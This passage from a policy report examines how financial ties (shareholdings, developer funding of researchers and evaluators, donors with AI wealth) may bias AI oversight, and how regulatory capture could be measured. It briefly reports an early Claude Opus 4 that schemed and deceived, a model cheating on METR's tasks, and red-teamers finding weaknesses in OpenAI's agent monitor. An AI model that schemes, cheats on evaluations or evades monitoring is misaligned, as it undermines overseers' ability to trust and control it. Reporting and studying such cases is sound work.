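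Jill Kriesky and colleagues (2013) surveyed two neighbouring counties near Pittsburgh and found that support for drilling was higher in the county with more drilling. They linked this difference to residents there being more likely to have a lease and to see drilling as an economic opportunity for the area. A weakness of both surveys is that people who already approve of drilling are more willing to sign a lease.

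The economists Viktar Fedaseyeu, Erik Gilje and Philip Strahan studied areas where fracking suddenly made underground gas and oil valuable. After the boom began, Republican candidates gained votes there at the expense of Democrats. The areas' members of the House of Representatives then voted more conservatively on many issues, including some unrelated to energy. This shift came from voters replacing their legislators, since individual legislators generally did not change how they voted.

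The boom depended on geology and new technology rather than local politics, so this is stronger causal evidence than a survey of leaseholders. But the drilling may also have attracted workers who already leaned Republican, changing who voted as well as what voters wanted. If AI money works the same way, a study of only those legislators who change their minds will miss most of the effect.

Data centres may have less political effect than drilling. They employ few people once construction ends, and they pay no royalties to their neighbours. In this respect most communities near data centres resemble Denton, Texas, where residents had most of the nuisance from gas wells but little of the profit, much of which went to people who lived elsewhere. In 2014 about 59% of Denton's voters chose the strictest rule, a ban on fracking inside the city, as the model in this report would predict. The state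 depended far more on drilling than the city did, and its legislature overrode the ban the following year.

This is a warning for AI oversight as well, since the industry strongly supports a proposal to override state AI laws. Local opposition to data centres could slow AI development, but a national government that relies on the boom could override that opposition.

### Who owns AI shares

According to the Congressional Research Service, eight large technology companies make up more than 40% of the S&P 500: Nvidia, Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta and Micron. Only some of them develop advanced AI models. Others sell chips or, in Apple's case, mainly phones. Owners of funds that track the index have a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic largely through investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet.

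Many Americans have some of this exposure, but few have much. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, 58% of families owned shares, either directly or through funds and retirement accounts, and the typical family among them held about $52,000. The wealthiest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares held by American households. Workers with a traditional pension, which promises a fixed income, have less at stake than the size of their pension fund suggests, because their employer must cover most losses.

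A family with $52,000 in shares, all in an S&P 500 fund, would have about $21,000 in the eight companies. If those companies are worth $20 trillion and stand for the whole AI industry, an equal split among some 130 million American households would give each about $150,000. The typical shareholding family owns far less than that. For harms that fall only on Americans, a rough application of the earlier model therefore implies that the family should, out of self-interest, want stricter rules than would be best for the country.

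The answer changes if AI's harms would fall equally on everyone in the world. An equal split would then be about $2,400 per person, or $6,000 for a family of two or three. The same American family, with $21,000, would own more than three times that amount and would prefer weaker rules than are best for the world. Rising share prices since 2022 have probably increased the typical family's holding, but they would have to raise it several times over to reverse the first result.

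### What voters want

In 2026 most Americans wanted AI regulation, even though many of them owned part of the industry. In March, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI (Axios, *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*, 2026). In May, 40% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely urgent and another 37% called it very urgent (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Fox News, 2026). An earlier Fox News poll found that majorities in every group favoured more caution.

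These majorities are large compared with the effects in the experiments on shares. A change of two percentage points, as in Finland, or even six, as in Israel, could decide a close election but would leave most voters in favour of regulation. However, the polls asked about regulation in general. Support may fall when a specific rule has a visible cost, such as a drop in the value of a retirement account, and the experiences of shareholders and other voters would differ most in such cases.

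In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, only 19% of Americans thought AI would have a positive effect on the economy, though 57% expected it to help medical research. Someone who doubts that AI will make the country richer has little reason to protect it for the sake of a few shares. That could change if share prices kept rising and people started to credit AI for their savings, or if a fund began to pay dividends.

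Comparisons between groups of voters provide only weak evidence about the effect of owning shares. Older Americans own much more stock than younger ones. In the Vanderbilt poll, 58% of people aged 65 and over supported regulation, almost the same as the 56% of people under 30. But in the earlier Fox News poll, men and voters over 65 were less likely than women and voters under 30 to want AI to develop more slowly. Share ownership could have a small effect here, since men also invest more than women on average, but other explanations fit just as well. For instance, young people worry more about losing their jobs to AI, and men tend to report less concern about many kinds of risk.

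No published study appears to have linked people's AI shareholdings to their views on AI rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses trust and perceived risk, not investments, to explain support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems among 1,099 American adults surveyed in 2023. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment on regulatory preferences, lists income, occupation and economic satisfaction among its measures, but not share ownership. Janus Henderson's *Investor Survey* (2026), designed to help financial advisers, asked 1,000 affluent Americans about investing in AI companies and using AI for financial advice, but not about AI rules.

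Income is a poor substitute for missing data on share ownership. A retired teacher with a modest income may have most of her savings in an index fund, while a well-paid young doctor with student debts may own no shares. A researcher whose survey recorded only income would wrongly expect the doctor to lose more from a fall in AI share prices.

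## Researchers, evaluators and advocacy groups that developers pay

Voters who want AI regulated rely on experts to tell them which risks are serious. So do most legislators and officials, few of whom can test a model or check a developer's technical report. They turn mainly to professors, testing organisations and advocacy groups, and many of these experts get something they need from the developers they assess.

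### Money, computing power, access and careers

Developers support outside experts with grants, fees and donations, and with gifts that cost the company much less than they are worth to the recipient. In March 2026 OpenAI gave MATS, a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers, about $120,000 worth of access to its products, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*. Gifts of computing power matter because experiments on large models need chips that most universities cannot afford.

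Access to models is harder to replace than money. A foundation can pay an evaluator's salaries, but only the developer can let the evaluator test a model before release, test it with its safeguards off, or read its unedited reasoning. The developer can refuse this access or limit what the evaluator may publish.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that an independent evaluator needs the freedom to judge and publish, the ability to run and repeat tests, and the means to keep testing over time. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but a company's computing credits as only partly so, because the company can withdraw them. In twelve African evaluation projects, teams that designed their own tests without controlling the computers, funding or model access behind them were at most partly independent. The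 sample is small, but the same problem could affect a well-funded laboratory in London that needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

The hope of a job can influence experts as well as officials. A doctoral student who wants to work for a developer has a reason to avoid offending it years before applying, and a supervisor may also avoid offending it for the student's sake.

Some research needs very little from developers. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) used about $70 of paid model access, which a Swiss public grant covered. Its disclosure form covers free computing power, model access, shares in AI companies and relatives who work for them, whether or not the researchers think these ties affected the work. Researchers cannot test an unreleased model's most dangerous abilities this independently.

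### Industry money in universities

The best-known warning about this funding compares technology companies with cigarette makers. In 1954, as the public learned of evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies promised in a newspaper advertisement to cooperate with health researchers. They set up a council that by 1986 said it had spent more than $130 million on research and supported nearly 2,600 papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how the industry's lawyers often chose the projects. The lawyers rejected proposals that accepted smoking was dangerous, and funded work on the basic science of cancer or on other possible causes, such as keeping pet birds. Much of the research was good, but it kept scientists busy with questions that did not threaten cigarette sales.

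Abdalla and Abdalla then checked whether computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had received money from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table gives the results for professors whose funding they could trace, and for all professors, assuming that those whose funding they could not trace had no ties to the companies.

| Tie to a large technology company | Traceable professors | All professors |
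|---|---|---|
| Direct research funding, all computer science | 52% | 29% |
| Any funding or past job, all computer science | 84% | 47% |
| Direct research funding, authors of AI ethics papers | 58% | 39% |
| Any funding or past job, authors of AI ethics papers | 97% | 65% |

The 97% figure is 32 of 33 people, and a professor who once did a summer internship counts the same as one with a large current grant. Abdalla and Abdalla also acknowledge that these four elite universities are unusual and that they cannot show companies intended to influence anyone. Researchers know what tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced the companies to release their internal papers.

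A newer count gives a much lower figure. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and co-authors, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Large technology companies funded about 10% of those published from 2018 to 2022, while public bodies and non-profits funded 51%. The industry's share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures come from the funders that researchers thank in their papers, so they miss consulting fees, old fellowships and undeclared gifts. A professor can also have a company grant for one project and public money for the next. The two counts can therefore both be right, and neither measures whether the money changed anyone's conclusions.

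Undeclared ties may be common, judging by research on social media. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found ties for 49% of the articles, but a reader could have identified a link to industry in only 20%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such ties. About a third of the academic editors who handled the articles also had ties.

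Bak-Coleman and colleagues found industry ties for only 21% of social media researchers, and a tenth of the researchers accounted for 79% of the industry's support, measured in years. But those who published most often in these journals almost always had a tie. A legislator who invites the most prominent experts to a hearing would therefore hear from a group with more industry ties than the field as a whole.

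Funding can also affect which questions researchers ask. In the social media study, industry ties were more common in articles about why people share misinformation than in articles about how platforms work. This could happen if companies preferred research that blames users, but also if scientists who study users needed the companies' data more. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not claim to have distinguished between these explanations.

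AI research has similar gaps. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on harm to users' thinking or mental health. They suggest industry's influence on universities as one cause, but this is their own judgement, and they also point out that such harms are hard to measure.

Companies fund work on AI safety. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that corporate research concentrates on alignment and testing before release, and pays less attention to problems such as bias in models already in use. People worried mainly about catastrophic risk might welcome that emphasis, but alignment research also makes products more useful, so developers have a commercial reason to fund it. Developers have much less reason to fund a study of whether governments should stop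 them from training larger models.

### Undisclosed ties in a policy paper

In 2024 seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which argued that lawmakers should demand strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, report that five of the seventeen had for-profit affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The others had co-founded companies that AI rules might affect, such as World Labs, Databricks and Together.ai. A note later added to the article disclosed that several of its authors had other affiliations but did not name them.

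The five may have held the same views without these jobs, and the other twelve signed the same text. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as an ally of industry. They worry that because a developer controls much of the evidence about its own models, requiring proof before regulating gives it a reason to collect or publish less evidence. That objection would apply even if none of the seventeen had any ties, but a legislator deciding how much weight to give the article would have wanted to know about those ties.

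### What sponsorship does to results in medicine

Medicine provides the best evidence on whether a sponsor's money changes what researchers find. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues systematically summarised 75 studies that compared industry-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with other research. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked, so if 50 of every 100 other studies reported this, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

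Lundh and colleagues did not find that sponsored trials were worse by the usual measures of quality. A company can run its trials well and still get favourable published results by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or by leaving disappointing trials unpublished.

Companies might also sponsor trials mainly of drugs that already look promising, which would produce a gap in results without any bias. The economist Tamar Oostrom accounted for this by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. A drug appeared about 0.15 standard deviations more effective when its manufacturer had paid for the trial. Unpublished results explained much of the difference, and it shrank after journals and regulators began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

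The effect can be much larger when researchers have more room for judgement. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of those whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the rest. The industry probably sought out people who already doubted the danger, so the gap can't be used to estimate how many minds its money changed. But a collection of expert opinions can be very misleading when a company chooses the experts, even if it doesn't change their views.

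Nobody has measured an equivalent effect for AI safety. But tests of AI models leave a lot to judgement, as an evaluation by METR (2026) illustrates. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR published both figures and said that neither was robust. An evaluator who wanted to please the developer could have published only the figure the developer preferred.

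### Why a tester may soften its findings

Suppose a testing firm charges a developer $500,000 per evaluation and expects ten more contracts from it. If a harsh report makes losing the developer 20 percentage points more likely, the report costs the firm $1 million in expected fees. A misleadingly mild report has a 3% chance of being exposed, which would cost the firm $20 million in lost business. That is an expected cost of $600,000, so a firm that cared only about money would soften the report.

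A non-profit evaluator that charges nothing faces a similar choice, but it risks losing access rather than fees. It may care deeply about safety and still hold back a criticism because it thinks it can do more good by staying on friendly terms with the developer and testing the next model. Since that is sometimes true, the evaluator can find it hard to notice when this reasoning has become an excuse.

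Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, have the same conflict of interest. They once sold their ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, starting with Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared how the two agencies rated the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings on average while it alone charged issuers, and the difference disappeared when Standard & Poor's started charging them too. Standard & Poor's raised its ratings mainly for bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit.

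The conflict did the most damage in the market for mortgage securities, where a few banks supplied much of the rating agencies' business. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Poor models and a fall in house prices explain part of this. But Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan (2012) found that securities from large issuers lost more value than similar ones from small issuers, especially among securities sold during the boom of 2004 to 2006. This suggests that the agencies had been more generous to their biggest customers.

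Like the rating agencies in the mortgage market, AI evaluators have only a few important customers. But a developer can currently release a model in most cases whatever an outside tester concludes, so it gains less from a lenient report than a bank gained from a top rating. If a law required models to pass a test before release, developers would have more reason to look for the most lenient tester, as banks could choose among rating agencies. In an Indian experiment, auditors of factory pollution reported more honestly when they were paid from a common pool and assigned at random.

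### How evaluators were funded in 2026

The main independent evaluators limit this dependence in different ways. METR, a non-profit, does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading developers. However, it uses large amounts of free model access from developers, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so at least one evaluator can find substantial funding elsewhere.

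Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their users or developers, generally charges market rates. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends this by comparing it with established industries in which evaluators earn fees. Apollo refuses any payment that depends on an evaluation's result, and any other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can earn profits but has a stated public purpose.

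Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, is funded by donations and paid work. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Before accepting a partner, Epoch AI considers whether it will have full editorial independence. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it does not subsidise companies.

| | Money from developers | Equity and other financial ties |
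|---|---|---|
| METR | None, but free access and tokens | Refuses donations from employees of leading developers |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees that do not depend on results | Keeps staff with a financial interest out of the evaluation |
| Epoch AI | Fees for evaluations, benchmarks and reports | Holds some AI and chip shares itself |

Epoch AI says it holds shares because they would give it more money if AI advances quickly, which is when its work would matter most. This is a sensible way to insure its budget, but it also gives the organisation a small share of the profits.

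A developer can still control information that an evaluator relies on, even if the evaluator refuses its fees. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. They informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The earlier *Clarifying METR's auditing role* similarly describes METR's work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations rather than audits.

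Outsiders also cannot see everything about these relationships. METR's confidentiality levels cover information about funding and its relations with developers as well as technical secrets, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Some secrecy is necessary, because a developer would not share a model's weaknesses with an evaluator that might leak them.

These evaluators have nonetheless criticised developers. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and noted that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests. In October METR reported several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, after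 a METR staff member and a researcher from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking it.

Apollo went further in 2025, when it advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic published this advice and said it had since fixed a fault in that version. This is strong evidence that an evaluator can give a developer very unwelcome advice and keep working. But developers choose which evaluators to invite, and if a developer avoids an evaluation because it expects trouble, the public does not find out.

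A company that sells tests may also want stricter rules than the public needs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a paper published under RAND's conflict-of-interest policy, recommends more testing and auditing of AI systems. Three of its contributors work for Irregular, which sells these services to developers and governments, and the paper discloses that its advice could expand Irregular's market. A testing firm can profit both from a law that requires tests and from lenient results that please its customers.

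### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI did not reveal that OpenAI had paid for the work until 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

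Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's role sooner and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for openness. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch AI had kept some back to check results independently. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke this promise, but outsiders had no way to verify that it had kept it when the o3 score appeared.

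In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and reported a score of about 10%. The lower score does not prove that OpenAI's first score was false, because OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power and on a different selection of problems. Still, Epoch AI published a figure embarrassing to its funder. It continued to do business with OpenAI and lists two further FrontierMath projects for the company in 2026. Keeping the payment secret did more harm than the payment itself, since readers who knew about it could have treated the first score more cautiously.

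### Advocacy groups and donors with AI wealth

Few AI safety groups take money directly from developers, but many rely on donors who have invested in those companies. No public register shows how much of the groups' income comes from such donors, so anyone trying to gauge this dependence has to work from individual cases.

Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder in the field. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and in 2025 he reportedly moved a stake worth about $500 million into a non-profit vehicle so that he would not profit from it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

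Coefficient Giving has given Epoch AI about $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The $48 million is roughly 95% of the donations for which Epoch AI lists an amount. Moskovitz's fortune comes mainly from Facebook and the software company Asana, so these grants would probably continue if Anthropic's shares collapsed. Epoch AI depends much more on Coefficient Giving's opinion of its work than on any developer's share price.

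Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports many AI safety groups. METR's listed sources of income include grants that the fund recommended. METR's ban on donations from developers' employees therefore does not exclude every donor who may profit from a developer.

Anthropic's stock market listing could make these ties far more important. If 1% of the $112 billion in shares that its founders have pledged to charity went to AI safety groups, those groups would receive $1.1 billion, almost 16 times what METR raised in six months. OpenAI's wealth may have a similar effect. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, owned about 26% of the company in October 2025 and promised to spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI.

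Suppose a group with a budget of $10 million gets $6 million of it from people who hold Anthropic shares. If a new law halved the share price and the donors cut their gifts in proportion, the group would lose $3 million, or 30% of its budget. Selling donated shares as soon as they arrive would protect the money the group already has, but its future income would still depend on Anthropic's success.

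That doesn't necessarily make the group want weak rules. Many of these donors give to AI safety because they fear AI, and some would reward a group for supporting a law that cost them money. The donors are more likely to have influence through which groups they choose to fund. Donors from Anthropic tend to believe that careful companies should build advanced AI before careless ones do, so they may prefer groups that want developers to be tested over groups that want them to stop. The outcome could shift without anyone changing their mind, as in the American districts where fracking took off, because some groups would grow while others closed.

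Some evidence counts against this worry. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he signed the letter. He has also said that his investment in Anthropic may have added to the number of companies racing to build dangerous AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international ban on superintelligence that would close down much of Anthropic's business. A very large gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gives the Future of Life Institute further independence.

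Questions about donors can also serve a developer's own interests. In 2025 OpenAI used its legal dispute with Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, to subpoena several non-profits that had criticised it. It demanded information about their funding, and one of its executives said the company wanted to know who was behind them. Encode AI, one of the groups, denied that Musk funded it, and several groups described the demands as intimidation. The public has a legitimate interest in who pays for advocacy, but a small group may stay quiet to avoid the legal costs of responding to a large company's demands.

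### Consultations that developers pay for

Developers have also paid to ask the public how AI should behave. In May 2023 OpenAI announced "Democratic Inputs to AI", a programme offering ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would test ways of consulting people. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI suggested questions about how its models should respond to users, such as when a chatbot should criticise public figures, and said the results would not be binding for the time being. In 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people on the written rules for its models, then adopted some of the changes suggested by their answers and rejected others.

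Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tested a more direct method in 2023, called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a chatbot and could propose their own, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model learns to follow in training, and trained a small model on it. About half of the ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The new model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version, and performed about as well on language and mathematics.

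This experiment showed that public opinions can measurably change a model's behaviour. However, it gave the public little power over Anthropic. The company's researchers helped decide which statements to remove and how to turn the rest into principles, and Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution for its products. It did add one principle from the experiment, about respect for disabled people, to the constitution for Claude 3.

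None of these exercises asked the public whether a developer should build a more powerful model or how long it should test one before release. Those decisions affect profits much more than decisions about how a chatbot should behave. A developer that pays for a consultation can choose questions on which any answer is acceptable to it, then cite the result as evidence of public consent. It can do this even if the participants speak freely and the organisers report every answer honestly. The tobacco industry's research council also protected cigarettes by controlling the agenda.

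These projects may still have been worth doing. They cost little, governments had hardly begun to hold consultations of their own, and any parliament can use the methods to ask harder questions. A developer could make a consultation more credible by promising beforehand to follow the result or explain publicly why it did not.

### The case for accepting developers' support

Defenders of industry funding say that nobody else will pay. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Google once spent about $1.5 billion on its DeepMind laboratory, as much as the US federal government spent on all non-defence academic AI research. Industry also produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024. The argument is convincing for research that requires training a large model, but weaker for evaluation and policy work, which costs far less. METR's fundraising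 shows that philanthropists will pay for some of this work. Public and non-profit money also supports about five times as many conference papers as technology companies do.

The claim that insiders know most is hard to dismiss, because developers hold the records of how people use their models and employ many of the best researchers. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) worried about the neutrality of industry research, and one, a policy manager at a non-profit, objected to the assumption that the companies' scientists must be right because they are the best. But the paper stresses how valuable the companies' data and talent are. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts hold equity in developers, and that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. An evaluator with no ties and little expertise might miss a danger that a former employee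 would recognise.

METR, Apollo and Epoch AI have all reported findings that developers would have preferred not to hear, so support from a developer does not reliably silence the groups that receive it. All three also have a reputation to protect and more than one source of income or access. A small university group with a single company grant has neither advantage, and if it decides not to start a project critical of the company, probably nobody outside the group will find out.

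## How to measure whether money has changed oversight

Most published research on AI policy documents who has money in AI developers, which is much easier than showing that the money changed a decision. A few research designs could show whether it did, but they need data that governments mostly do not publish.

### A standard of proof

After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, commentators on the left and right blamed captured regulators, often without solid evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, responded with a stricter standard. Anyone who claims that an industry has captured a policy should:

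1. define what the public interest required, in a way that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
3. show that the industry deliberately acted to bring this about, and that its action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

Researchers most often skip the third step. An industry may benefit from a rule because officials made a mistake, or because a rule that is good for the public also suits companies. Neither the benefit nor a motive is enough to prove that the industry influenced the rule. Carpenter and Moss compare a motive to a son's bitter quarrel with his father days before the father is murdered. The police should question the son, but a jury could not convict him on the quarrel alone.

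An 1892 letter that scholars have long quoted as proof of regulatory capture is weak evidence, because it shows only what one interested observer predicted. In the letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railways' view as it grew older.

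Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book in The New Rambler, calls their definition exceptionally demanding. Even their strongest American candidate, the board that once controlled which airlines could enter the market, falls short on the third step.

The standard also leaves out economic ties that can distort oversight without any company acting, such as a legislator's own AI shares or a minister's fear of losing a data centre. To study these, a researcher has to replace the industry's action in the third step with the economic tie and show that the decision would have been different without that tie.

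Capture also comes in degrees. In weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of a rule, but the public is still better off than with no rule. In strong capture, the public would be better off abolishing or replacing the rule. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for influence that loosens rules, the kind most critics of AI developers fear. For example, President Trump's order on vetting models shortened the proposed review from 90 days to 30, and a researcher would want to know how much of that reduction was due to the industry.

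### Choosing a baseline

For the first step, Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that researchers could use statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld to define the public interest. This works well when an agency ignores a legal duty. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 could serve as baselines. However, the US government's review of new models is voluntary, so there is no federal testing duty to measure it against.

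According to Short's *In Search of the Public Interest*, many statutes just tell an agency to act in the public interest, and little is known about how agencies decide what that is. Economists might instead add up a rule's costs and benefits. For AI, the result would depend mostly on the chance of a catastrophe, which experts disagree about enormously. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* says people have long failed to find an objective test for capture because its usual definition includes a value judgement.

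Public opinion is another possible baseline. In December 2025 the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

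People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, a gap about four times as large as for either of the other two features. The average includes the roughly 43% of pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. Where the aims differed, the figures imply that people chose safety about 60% of the time. The preference was statistically clear in every country except China, and was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. Americans also preferred rules written by governments to rules written by firms. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that, of the major powers' approaches, the American one, with its emphasis on innovation and the market, fits public preferences worst.

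This is useful evidence about the direction people want policy to take, but an imperfect measure of the public interest. Nobody had to say how long they would wait for a useful medical model in exchange for a given reduction in risk, so the result is compatible with either a seven-day or a 300-day review. The questions also concerned AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and people might answer differently about testing advanced models before release.

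Survey respondents can also be wrong about the risks. Those who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly, so a company that persuades people AI is harmless can change the baseline. A policy would then match public opinion because the industry had influenced both. A survey of today's adults also leaves out future generations.

Comparing officials directly with the public could also mislead, because officials might want looser rules than voters do even if none of them owned AI shares. Respondents with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did, and most legislators and senior officials belong to this group.

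### Evidence that policy moved, and why

The second step requires at least two dated versions of a policy. Drafts are the best source, because a researcher can mark each change as stricter or looser before finding out who asked for it. For example, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* repeats a complaint that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models became weaker with each draft until its protections for human rights were optional. Anyone with all the drafts could check this by comparing them.

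Rules can also weaken while their wording stays the same. One expert told Wei and colleagues that enforcers had sometimes let technology companies break old rules for ten years because the enforcers did not understand what was happening. The expert gave the example of Facebook letting advertisers target housing ads by race. Measuring this for AI would require records of how long officials tested each model, which requirements they waived and whom they penalised.

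A researcher must also know what each company wanted beforehand, since developers often disagree. The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 burdened Anthropic and possibly helped its rivals, so calling them a move towards or away from "the industry" would hide this difference.

The third step needs dated records of contacts and financial ties, because a meeting cannot have influenced a draft written before it. Statistics on lobbying are a poor substitute. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that in 2023 industry hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington, and that 77% of the registered meetings senior members of the European Commission held on AI were with industry. These figures show that companies had far more access than anyone else, but not how often they got what they asked for.

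### What studies of AI policy have measured

Because most information about industry influence is private, Wei and colleagues asked people who might have seen it. They first drew up a framework from earlier research on capture. It separates possible outcomes, such as weak rules or uneven enforcement, from the channels through which companies might cause them. In 17 interviews in early 2024, they showed experts a list of channels and asked which mattered most.

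| Channel | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence through universities and researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
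| Media capture | Influence through news organisations | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, hospitality and speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying or disrupting official work | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

The counts show in how many interviews experts treated a channel as important, not how much the channel changed policy. The list may have prompted some answers. The sample was not random, and it excluded anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The counts also go out of date quickly. Only four experts named donations and gifts, but a little over two years later AI campaign groups had raised well over $100 million.

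The interviews are most valuable for their specific claims, which other researchers can check. For instance, experts said that companies had sought a broad exemption for open-source models in the EU's AI Act and a higher computing-power threshold for its strictest duties. An expert may well know that companies made these requests, but it is much harder to know what officials would have done without them.

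News reports provide evidence that does not depend on experts' memories. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* sorts the industry's tactics into 27 patterns, from lobbying and private meetings to exaggerating what a technology can do. Birhane and her colleagues found 249 instances of these patterns in 100 news articles. They took 25 of the articles from a collection they had shared among themselves and 75 from Reuters' coverage around three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

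The results depended heavily on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers supplied and 3% of those from Reuters, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%. The lobbying figures don't measure how common lobbying is, because people who study capture share articles about it, while a news agency reports summits, lawsuits and announcements. Lobbying that succeeds quietly may never appear in the news.

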